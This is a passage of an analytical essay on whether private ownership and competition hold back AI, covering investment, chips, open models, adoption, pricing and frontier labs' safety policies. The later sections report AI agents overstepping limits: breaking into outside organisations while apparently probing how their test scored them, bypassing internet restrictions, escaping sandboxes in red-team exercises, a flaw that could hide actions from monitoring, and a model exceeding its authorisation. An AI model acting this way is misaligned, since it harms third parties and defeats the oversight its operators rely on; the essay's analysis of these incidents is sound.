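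In an earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that progress accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024. Companies have reason to train their models with tests in mind, so the index may exaggerate progress on ordinary work. But progress would still be rapid even if the index exaggerated it considerably.

Investment has grown even faster. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $400 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025. Their planned spending for 2026 was about $640 billion in January and about $725 billion in the spring. By October the range was $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

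The money came largely from profits that owners might otherwise have taken out, so the spending fits what Marx called accumulation. According to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the four companies invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion from their operations. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the same months of 2025, but nothing in 2026.

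Shareholders have started to object. The companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after they published their results in October, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Three of the four had invested about $45 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in. If shareholders force the companies to cut back, private ownership will plainly be limiting AI, because the pace of development will depend on the return that owners expect. Shareholders had not forced such cuts by the autumn of 2026, and Bank of America thought spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

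### Chips, memory and power

Some things take time to build, however much money a company has. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

A shortage comes from ownership if it would ease under different owners. The electricity shortage mostly would not, because a public laboratory would also have to wait until the grid had enough power lines and generators to supply a new data centre. A government could move its laboratory to the front of the queue, but then somebody else would wait longer.

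Chips are a mixed case. Factories for the most advanced chips take years to build, whoever owns them. But Nvidia dominates the market for specialised AI chips, so it can charge much more than they cost to make. That power does come from ownership. If the factories are already making all the chips they can, though, a lower price wouldn't produce more of them. AI companies would just have more money to bid for the same chips. Nvidia's profits hold AI back only if they keep the total number of chips lower than it could be.

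Ownership probably matters more for memory. AI chips need a fast kind of memory that comes almost entirely from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A memory maker can lose money for years if it builds one factory too many, so it has reason to build cautiously even when customers are asking for more. A public planner could build ahead of demand, though taxpayers would bear the loss if the demand never came.

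American export controls stop companies from selling the most advanced chips to China, but the government rather than the chips' owners imposes them.

Duplicated work is a better argument for the fettering thesis. In Epoch's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to score above 153, in November 2025. OpenAI passed that level in December and Anthropic in February 2026. In July and August, xAI, Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models that scored between 153 and 158. Eight companies therefore paid to reach roughly the same level within nine months. A public project that pooled their chips and researchers could have paid to reach it once and spent the rest of the money on developing more capable models.

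A public project might also have chosen the wrong approach. If governments had pooled their resources in early 2024, the project might have spent its money on larger models of the older kind, which were improving less than half as fast as the reasoning models that followed. When several companies try different approaches, one company's mistake matters less. A critic also has to explain why voters would have given a public project hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

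### How long secrets last

If secrecy seriously delays progress, companies outside the leading labs should stay far behind. Open models offer a rough test of this. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run or adapt it.

Release dates in Epoch's table show how long open models have taken to match closed ones. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 140 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI's o1 passed that level. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 146 in November 2025, nearly seven months after OpenAI's o3. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157, just over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro passed that score. These lags are approximate. Epoch's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3 is about 155 to 160, which would put its lag anywhere from three to seven months.

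A delay of a few months is much shorter than a patent's term, which can last twenty years, so the main harm from secrecy here is probably duplicated effort. These open models also came from private firms, so private ownership doesn't always keep a model closed.

The lag also leaves out models that nobody outside a company can use. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can build on the results, but they can't give the model their own problems. This is use fettering if OpenAI could safely offer the model and withholds it to stay ahead of rivals. If the model is dangerous, or too expensive to offer widely, a public laboratory might have withheld it too.

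### Cursor, and reasons for shutting people out

Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose between several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. In 2026 SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, which meant OpenAI was supplying a direct competitor. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and it was already training a model with Cursor (Fortune, 2026).

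On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and provide no new ones before then. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It added that as AI became more capable, it had to be more careful about who used its forthcoming model, Astra.

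Explanations like this one often mix safety reasons with business reasons. Three questions help to separate them. Does the restriction apply to everyone who poses the same danger, or only to a competitor? Would the company lift it once the danger had passed, or once someone paid enough? Would a public laboratory with no competitors have imposed the same restriction?

If a lab finds that its model could help someone make a biological weapon and blocks those requests for every customer, it is responding to the danger, and a public laboratory would have good reason to do the same. If the lab blocked them only for customers of a rival's product, it would be protecting its market share.

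OpenAI's decision looks more like the second case, though not entirely. According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers could still have used supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts. A dangerous user could have done so too. The market research firm thought OpenAI had turned access to its models into "a competitive instrument". Still, a supplier has an ordinary reason to be wary of a customer that has broken its terms before, and a public laboratory would presumably want its contracts kept too.

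Cursor never lost access. OpenAI extended it on the day of the deadline, and on 2 December announced a new agreement that also covered Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which calls Cursor by its new name, Grok Build, reports that the agreement includes stronger protections over how people use the models and what they produce. Neither company disclosed the price. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market flotation and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, but these are unconfirmed.

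The case therefore shows that a lab can threaten to cut off a competitor's customers, and that this can hurt business, but it is weak evidence that people are going without AI. The lasting effect may be that developers now hesitate to rely on a model that its owner could withdraw at less than eleven weeks' notice.

### Who uses AI, and what they gain

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely between surveys. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes, most of them small. The share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work. More than a third of these respondents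 worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, and an organisation counted as using AI even if only one department used a chatbot.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the report on McKinsey's survey, also reports that only 37 per cent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Yet 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive, and the share of large organisations using AI agents widely had risen from 27 to 40 per cent.

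These answers are people's impressions of their own firms, and a manager who has paid for AI may want to believe that it works. But even if the answers are accurate, flat profits don't show that AI is being wasted. In Marx's example, once every capitalist had adopted the new method, their profits were the same as before and only customers gained. If competing firms all use AI to answer customers faster, the customers may get all the benefit.

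Slow uptake alone also doesn't show that capitalism is holding AI back, because people need time to learn a tool and reorganise their work around it. Factories, for example, took decades to change their layouts to suit electric motors. Such delays should shrink as people gain experience, and they should affect public hospitals as much as private banks. Fettering by the profit motive should last longer, and should be worst where the people who would benefit have little money.

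Programming shows how quickly people can adopt AI when they face few obstacles. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 129,134 projects on the code-sharing website GitHub, found signs of coding agents in 16 to 23 per cent of them only months after the agents became widely available. Programmers could often try these tools without asking anyone to redesign a workplace.

McKinsey's survey also allows a very rough comparison of public and private organisations. Overall, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI, compared with fewer than one in five in the public and social sector. Only 71 people from that sector answered, and this is just one use of AI, but the result does not support the idea that organisations use AI more readily when they don't need to make a profit.

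### More code than software

Programming is also where researchers can best follow what happens after people adopt AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

Developers who had adopted all three generations of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that other people can use. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps on four large marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps during their first three months had not.

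They think human work is the bottleneck. An agent can write a program in minutes, but somebody still has to check it, fit it in with everything else and decide whether to publish it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and this human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other.

A simplified version of their model has only two ingredients, code and review, which matter equally. If 1 stands for the original amount of each, then

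output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as 1 − 1/0.25. If code rises to 2.8, which is 180 per cent more, and the amount of review stays the same, output rises to 1.24. If the amount of code became infinite, output would still reach only 1.26. To go further, the firm would have to review more, review faster or find a way to need less review.

Public ownership would not remove this bottleneck, since a public hospital would also want someone to check its software. A different system might train more reviewers or give them more time, and a company in a hurry may well do too little of both. But the study compares developers with and without AI, all under capitalism, so we can't use it to estimate how much difference another system would make.

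It may also understate the gains, because Demirer and colleagues could not count software that companies build for their own use. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had built such software instead of buying it.

### The price of answering an email

Under Marx's wage limit, a firm buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. The limit still matters for tasks such as answering a customer's email.

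The median customer service worker in the United States earned just over $20 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so an email that takes six minutes to answer costs about $2 in wages. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens the model read and $25 per million it wrote. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. If the model reads 6,000 tokens of company policy and past messages and writes a 400-token reply, the firm pays 3 cents for the reading and 1 cent for the writing.

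At that price, a worker would have to earn less than 40 cents an hour to be cheaper than the model. Even if someone on $20 an hour spends two minutes checking each reply, the total is 71 cents per reply, and the firm saves more than half the wage. Low pay therefore does very little to stop firms from using AI for a task like this.

Suppose a customer wants a refund, and the model has to look up the order, read the rules, check the payment and correct its own mistakes. If this takes 20 steps, and the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500 at each one, the bill is $2.25. An American who could do the job in six minutes would cost $2, and a worker abroad who earned $2 an hour would cost 20 cents, so the firm would keep either of them. Anthropic's discounts on text that a model reads repeatedly could bring the bill below the American's wage, but the bill would have to fall by more than nine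 tenths to undercut the worker abroad.

The supplier's profit may also matter. If processing that refund cost Anthropic only $1.50, a public laboratory that charged at cost would make the model cheaper than the American worker. At Anthropic's higher price, the firm leaves a useful technology unused. On these invented figures, private ownership would be fettering the use of AI, though the worker might welcome keeping the job.

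About 20 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. So price holds some firms back, but most respondents reported no such limit, and the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall. The wage limit is likely to last longest for long tasks in places where wages are low.

### What people use it for

Evidence about the purposes of AI is indirect because the companies' investment figures don't separate one use from another. A data centre can run a program that sells shoes or one that looks for new drugs.

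Google is the clearest case of advertising shaping an AI product's prospects. Its managers admitted in October 2026 that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, Finance.ua reports. Alphabet still invested more than $50 billion in the quarter, although Kenneth Arrow's argument about monopolists suggests that Google would be slow to replace its own profitable product. Competition seems to have overcome any reluctance. It also gives Google a strong reason to put more advertisements in its AI answers, whether or not they improve the answers.

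Respondents to McKinsey's survey most often reported higher revenue from using AI in marketing and sales, and lower costs from using it in supply chains, customer service and manufacturing. This fits the complaint that firms develop and use technology for profit, although cheaper manufacturing may also benefit the wider public.

OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts are a counterexample of sorts. Few customers will pay for a proof in pure mathematics, yet the company used expensive computers to produce hundreds of them. It may have done so partly to show off its model, but mathematicians can still use the proofs. To know whether such work is typical, we would need to know how much computing power goes to science and medicine and how much to advertising, which companies generally don't publish.

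### Longer days

G. A. Cohen predicted that competing firms would turn higher productivity into more output rather than more leisure. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that his prediction holds for AI.

Researchers used diaries in which about 124,000 Americans outside the technology sector each recorded how they spent one day between 2004 and 2023. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After the release of ChatGPT, being at the 75th percentile of exposure rather than the 25th was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. Over the whole two decades, the same gap in exposure to AI of all kinds was associated with 2.25 more hours, or about half that when they compared people within the same occupation. People in more exposed jobs also had less leisure, mainly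 less time for relaxing, socialising and travelling.

The pattern was strongest where firms faced stiff competition for customers and where workers had little bargaining power. Jiang and colleagues argue that the gains from AI in those settings went to companies or their customers, so workers never became well enough off to choose shorter hours. Their argument is close to Cohen's, although they reached it through mainstream economics.

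They identify other causes too. Pay was higher in more exposed jobs, so some people may have worked longer because an extra hour earned them more. We can call that fettering only if we decide that they chose badly. Surveillance is a less comfortable explanation. When offices closed in 2020, hours rose more among people who could work from home in jobs more exposed to AI that monitors staff.

The result for ChatGPT needs some caution. The study measured exposure to AI rather than use of it, and 3.75 hours is a surprisingly large effect for the first year of a tool that many workers had barely tried. The diaries stop in 2023, before coding agents and most of the models in Epoch's table. They also come from one country, and a study of German workers might find something else, since Bertram's figures showed that Germans and Americans have divided the gains from technology differently in the past.

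In McKinsey's more recent but cruder survey, 47 per cent of middle managers and ordinary employees reported at least one bad effect of AI at work, compared with 31 per cent of executives and senior managers. The list of effects included stress, mental fatigue and pressure to take on more.

### A verdict on each kind of fettering

Frontier AI is not absolutely fettered. Models are improving faster than they were in 2023, and the largest backers of the companies that make them are investing nearly everything their own businesses earn.

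Relative development fettering is possible but unproven. The case for it rests on eight companies duplicating each other's work and on cautious investment in areas such as memory. Today's system is probably slower than a public project with the same money and the right technical approach would have been, but it is hard to believe that a real government would have met both conditions. Capitalism has almost certainly been faster than an ordinary public laboratory on a normal research budget would have been.

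The evidence for use fettering is better, and it comes mainly from what happens to the gains. Most slow adoption looks like ordinary delay. Firms look first for sales and lower costs, and the one large study of working hours found longer working days where competition was strongest. A system that gave workers more say could plausibly do better, though stronger unions or laws might achieve much of the same improvement without replacing capitalism. Private prices and restrictions on access seem to have had a smaller effect so far, but we know least about the models that companies keep to themselves.

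Net fettering would require another system to get more out of AI in total, and nobody has shown that one would. In programming, for example, today's tools raised commits by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. A slower system whose tools raised commits by only 100 per cent would still do better if better reviewing turned them into 40 per cent more releases. On the simplified formula above, extra code could not raise releases that much without more review, so such a system would have to put much more effort into checking what AI produces.

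## What competition has done to safety at the frontier labs

Frontier AI is developing fast, but the race account is right only if competition has also made the companies less careful. The best evidence would be how much each lab spent on safety as its lead over the others grew or shrank, but outsiders can't easily track that. They can read the safety rules the labs publish and look at what the labs did in 2026 after their own systems broke into other organisations' computers.

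Every frontier lab has rivals, so nobody can observe how careful OpenAI would have been without them. Comparing a lab with its own past doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because its models have become more dangerous over the same years in which its competitors caught up. Either change could have led it to rewrite its rules.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe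 harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The race account predicts a rule like this, since a lab that fears being the only careful one will want permission to be less careful. Critics objected to the rule when it appeared, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI can defend the clause without mentioning its market share. If a rival's model already helps anyone break into a bank, blocking such requests in OpenAI's model won't protect the bank much, because thieves can use the rival's. The safeguard would inconvenience honest customers as much as before and achieve less. A public laboratory might relax its rules for the same reason.

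But every lab can make this argument. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, and four labs at 80 all follow OpenAI's rule. A fifth lab releases a model at 30. Each of the four could then drop to 31 and say that its change adds little to a danger the fifth lab created. Criminals would have five poorly guarded models to choose from, and if one company repaired its safeguards, they could switch to another. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

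The clause is evidence of what OpenAI expected from its rivals, but it reveals little about how OpenAI treated its own models. The Decoder mentions more direct evidence of that, reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, as we would expect from a company in a race. But OpenAI was also using more automated tests, which can be quicker without being worse.

OpenAI kept the policy in use alongside its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act. The clause may not last, since Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company was planning changes.

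### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stricter promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did.

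Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the company's commitment to pause depend on the competition. Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still hold back. The first three rows of the table below summarise the appendix, and the fourth gives the remaining case.

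| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All its close competitors can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| One competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
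| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The first two promises cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. According to the race account, the danger is greatest in the fourth row. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

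The change also fits the definition of race dynamics unusually well. A lab in a race cuts precautions because it expects rivals to do so. Anthropic says in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but it loosened the rule because it thought that situation likely enough to prepare for. An executive gave TIME much the same reason, according to Semafor, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

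A more practical explanation is that the old policy had a single trigger, and Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which tests will show a model has become dangerous or which protections will be enough. A lab without rivals might have found such a trigger unworkable too. This is a good reason for a more flexible rule, but it doesn't explain why the flexibility should depend on how far ahead Anthropic is.

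Some critics had expected Anthropic to give way. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that fundraising and competitive pressure drove the company's decisions more than its formal safety rules did. This was an outsider's inference, but the February policy supports at least the part about competition.

Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases let outside experts review it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are just as risky, as in the fourth row, the report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board. But these duties delay a company much less than a pause would, because Anthropic does not have to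 finish a report before each release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July and still contained an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Of all the labs' rules, this is the strongest evidence for the race account, because the company itself names competition as the reason. The reason is also flattering, because a lab that believes the world is safer with it in the lead can treat staying there as a duty, even if doing so is also good for its business.

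### After the break-ins

The most serious test of the labs' conduct came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test they were taking would score them.

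On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

We would expect a badly configured test from a company in a hurry, but also from one doing something for the first time. A public laboratory with the same agents could have made the same mistakes. To blame competition, we would need to know whether somebody skipped a check to save time, and we can't infer that from the word "misconfigured".

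The race account also predicts secrecy, but the companies were more open than it suggests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research examine its defences. It may have had little choice, since Hugging Face had already gone public and an investigation would have been hard to avoid. Anthropic's disclosure is harder to explain this way, though by then the subject was in the news, and a company that came forward could expect a milder reception than one exposed by others.

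Most of what anyone knows about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them, though outside reviews are a partial check. In October, METR and Redwood said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

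### Labs that stopped while others carried on

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work in 2026 while their rivals continued, which shows that competition leaves labs some choice. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, is training in which a model tries things and earns rewards for success.

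| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced |

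Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in training got past internet restrictions on the 20th and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company then set teams of agents to try to escape from its own systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

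The simplest version of the race account is wrong. OpenAI waited until October to restart, even though Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's pause.

The pauses set OpenAI back very little, however. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. Even if OpenAI had made no progress for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, it would have fallen about one point behind that trend. Epoch's margin of error for a single model can be larger than that. A six-month pause would have put it seven points behind, and no lab has tried one.

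Each pause also followed an accident that could hurt the company itself. Competition should mainly weaken precautions that protect other people and that customers don't notice. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so even a selfish one might stop to fix the problem. By late September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, had been investigating the labs for weeks, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*.

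OpenAI sometimes went ahead rather than delay. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it began releasing Astra, though it limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A lab with no rivals might have taken longer to decide on the release.

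The shelved release is better evidence against the race account. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. It was a bad time for OpenAI to give up a new product, because it was hurrying to sign up investors before Anthropic listed its shares, according to two Reuters sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. But customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back. A stricter test would be whether a lab held back a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

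Anthropic came closer to such a test in its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was still fighting this in court in October, having won in a district court and lost on appeal. Anthropic had given up a large customer to protect people who would mostly never buy its products. The refusal may have helped it recruit staff, but a company that cared only about its position in the race would probably have accepted the government's terms.

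The pauses and refusals suggest that competition limits how long a lab will stop and for what reasons, but not that it makes stopping impossible.

### Asking everyone to slow down

Companies in a race should want limits that apply to everyone but that none of them would accept alone, and the labs have repeatedly asked for such limits. In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much AI already speeds up its own development. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

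Lab employees took up the idea in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

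Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If companies will reliably delay risky models on their own, the collective action problem is smaller than Amodei thinks. Meta's delay is one case in Zuckerberg's favour, but we can't infer from it what Meta would do if a delay threatened to put it out of the race.

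It is easy to suspect that the leading labs want a pause because they are ahead. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that on 1 June, weeks after investors had valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, and that three days later it published its case for a possible pause. A company that knows its rivals will refuse to pause can gain from appearing responsible without ever having to slow down.

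Whether a pause would help the leading labs depends on whom it covered. Open models were only a few months behind closed ones, and Moonshot offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If only the leading American labs stopped for six months, their customers could soon get something similar for less. If everybody stopped, the leaders would keep their advantage. A leader that cared only about profit would therefore ask for a pause that covered everyone, but so would one frightened of its own technology, so we can't infer a leader's motive from the request.

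The pattern of support doesn't settle the matter either. Zuckerberg had a commercial reason to object, because Meta reached the frontier later than the others and a freeze would have kept it behind. But Musk's xAI was also a latecomer, and he agreed with Amodei. He had a different interest, since his company was renting computing power to Anthropic under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, according to the share prospectus cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

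The employees who wrote the letter are harder to accuse of self-interest, because many people at these companies own shares or hope to, and stand to lose money if their employer slows down. Anthropic's listing alone was expected to make thousands of its current and former staff millionaires on paper.

We learn more from what the companies accepted on their own. Outside evaluators may find dangers that a lab has missed or played down, and they make it harder for the lab to hide cuts to its precautions. But they don't slow a lab down unless somebody acts on what they find. In the ten days after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic prepared and launched a new flagship model, and it cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent that month. This is consistent with Amodei's position, because he never proposed that Anthropic should slow down by itself, and according to the race account, a company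 in Anthropic's position wouldn't do so.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company can adopt most of these measures without losing time to its rivals. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

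A voluntary accord can still help if each company mainly needs to know what the others are doing. If an auditor reports that a rival has kept its safeguards, a company has one less excuse for dropping its own. But Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about rivals' *capabilities* usually made the race in their model more dangerous, so what the auditors report, and to whom, matters a good deal.

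On balance, the calls for coordination support the race account but don't prove it. The companies say they are caught in a collective action problem, and their rules and most of their conduct fit that description. The problem can be real even if they would also profit from the solution, but because they might, outsiders shouldn't let the leading companies decide whom a pause would cover. Earlier that month, OpenAI had gone further than a voluntary accord by calling for mandatory national rules. That call would be stronger evidence of sincerity if OpenAI kept supporting the rules once they became expensive.

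### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October, and on 19 November the company became the first frontier lab to trade on a stock exchange. The offering and a concurrent private sale raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A prospectus is a useful source on competition because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. But it is biased toward listing risks, because lawyers include every one they can think of so that no shareholder can later complain of not having been warned.

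Anthropic told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that did without them, according to Yeni Şafak. This is the central claim of the race account, and the company had reason to word it carefully. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warned that the wider industry might not adopt similar measures.

A delay would hurt Anthropic, which earned more than 80 per cent of its latest quarter's revenue from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lose four fifths of its income if it released nothing for six months, because customers might keep using the newest Claude they could get. But they would have much less reason to do so if a rival had released something better. Marx's innovator was in a similar position, earning his extra profit only until others had copied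 his method.

Anthropic's plans for keeping up are more worrying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that new models could then arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. It is therefore telling investors that competition requires it to develop AI in a way that may be too fast for its own safety checks. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

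Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and worries about extinction, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own, beyond accepting the evaluators. This is his reading of a long legal document, but it is consistent with the fourth row of the table on Anthropic's policy.

Money alone would not stop Anthropic from pausing for a few months. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports, from an amended filing, that the company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice that year's bill, even before it sold any shares. But the company has to keep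 growing to afford its longer commitments, because its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion would come to slightly less than $69.8 billion over a year, even before salaries.

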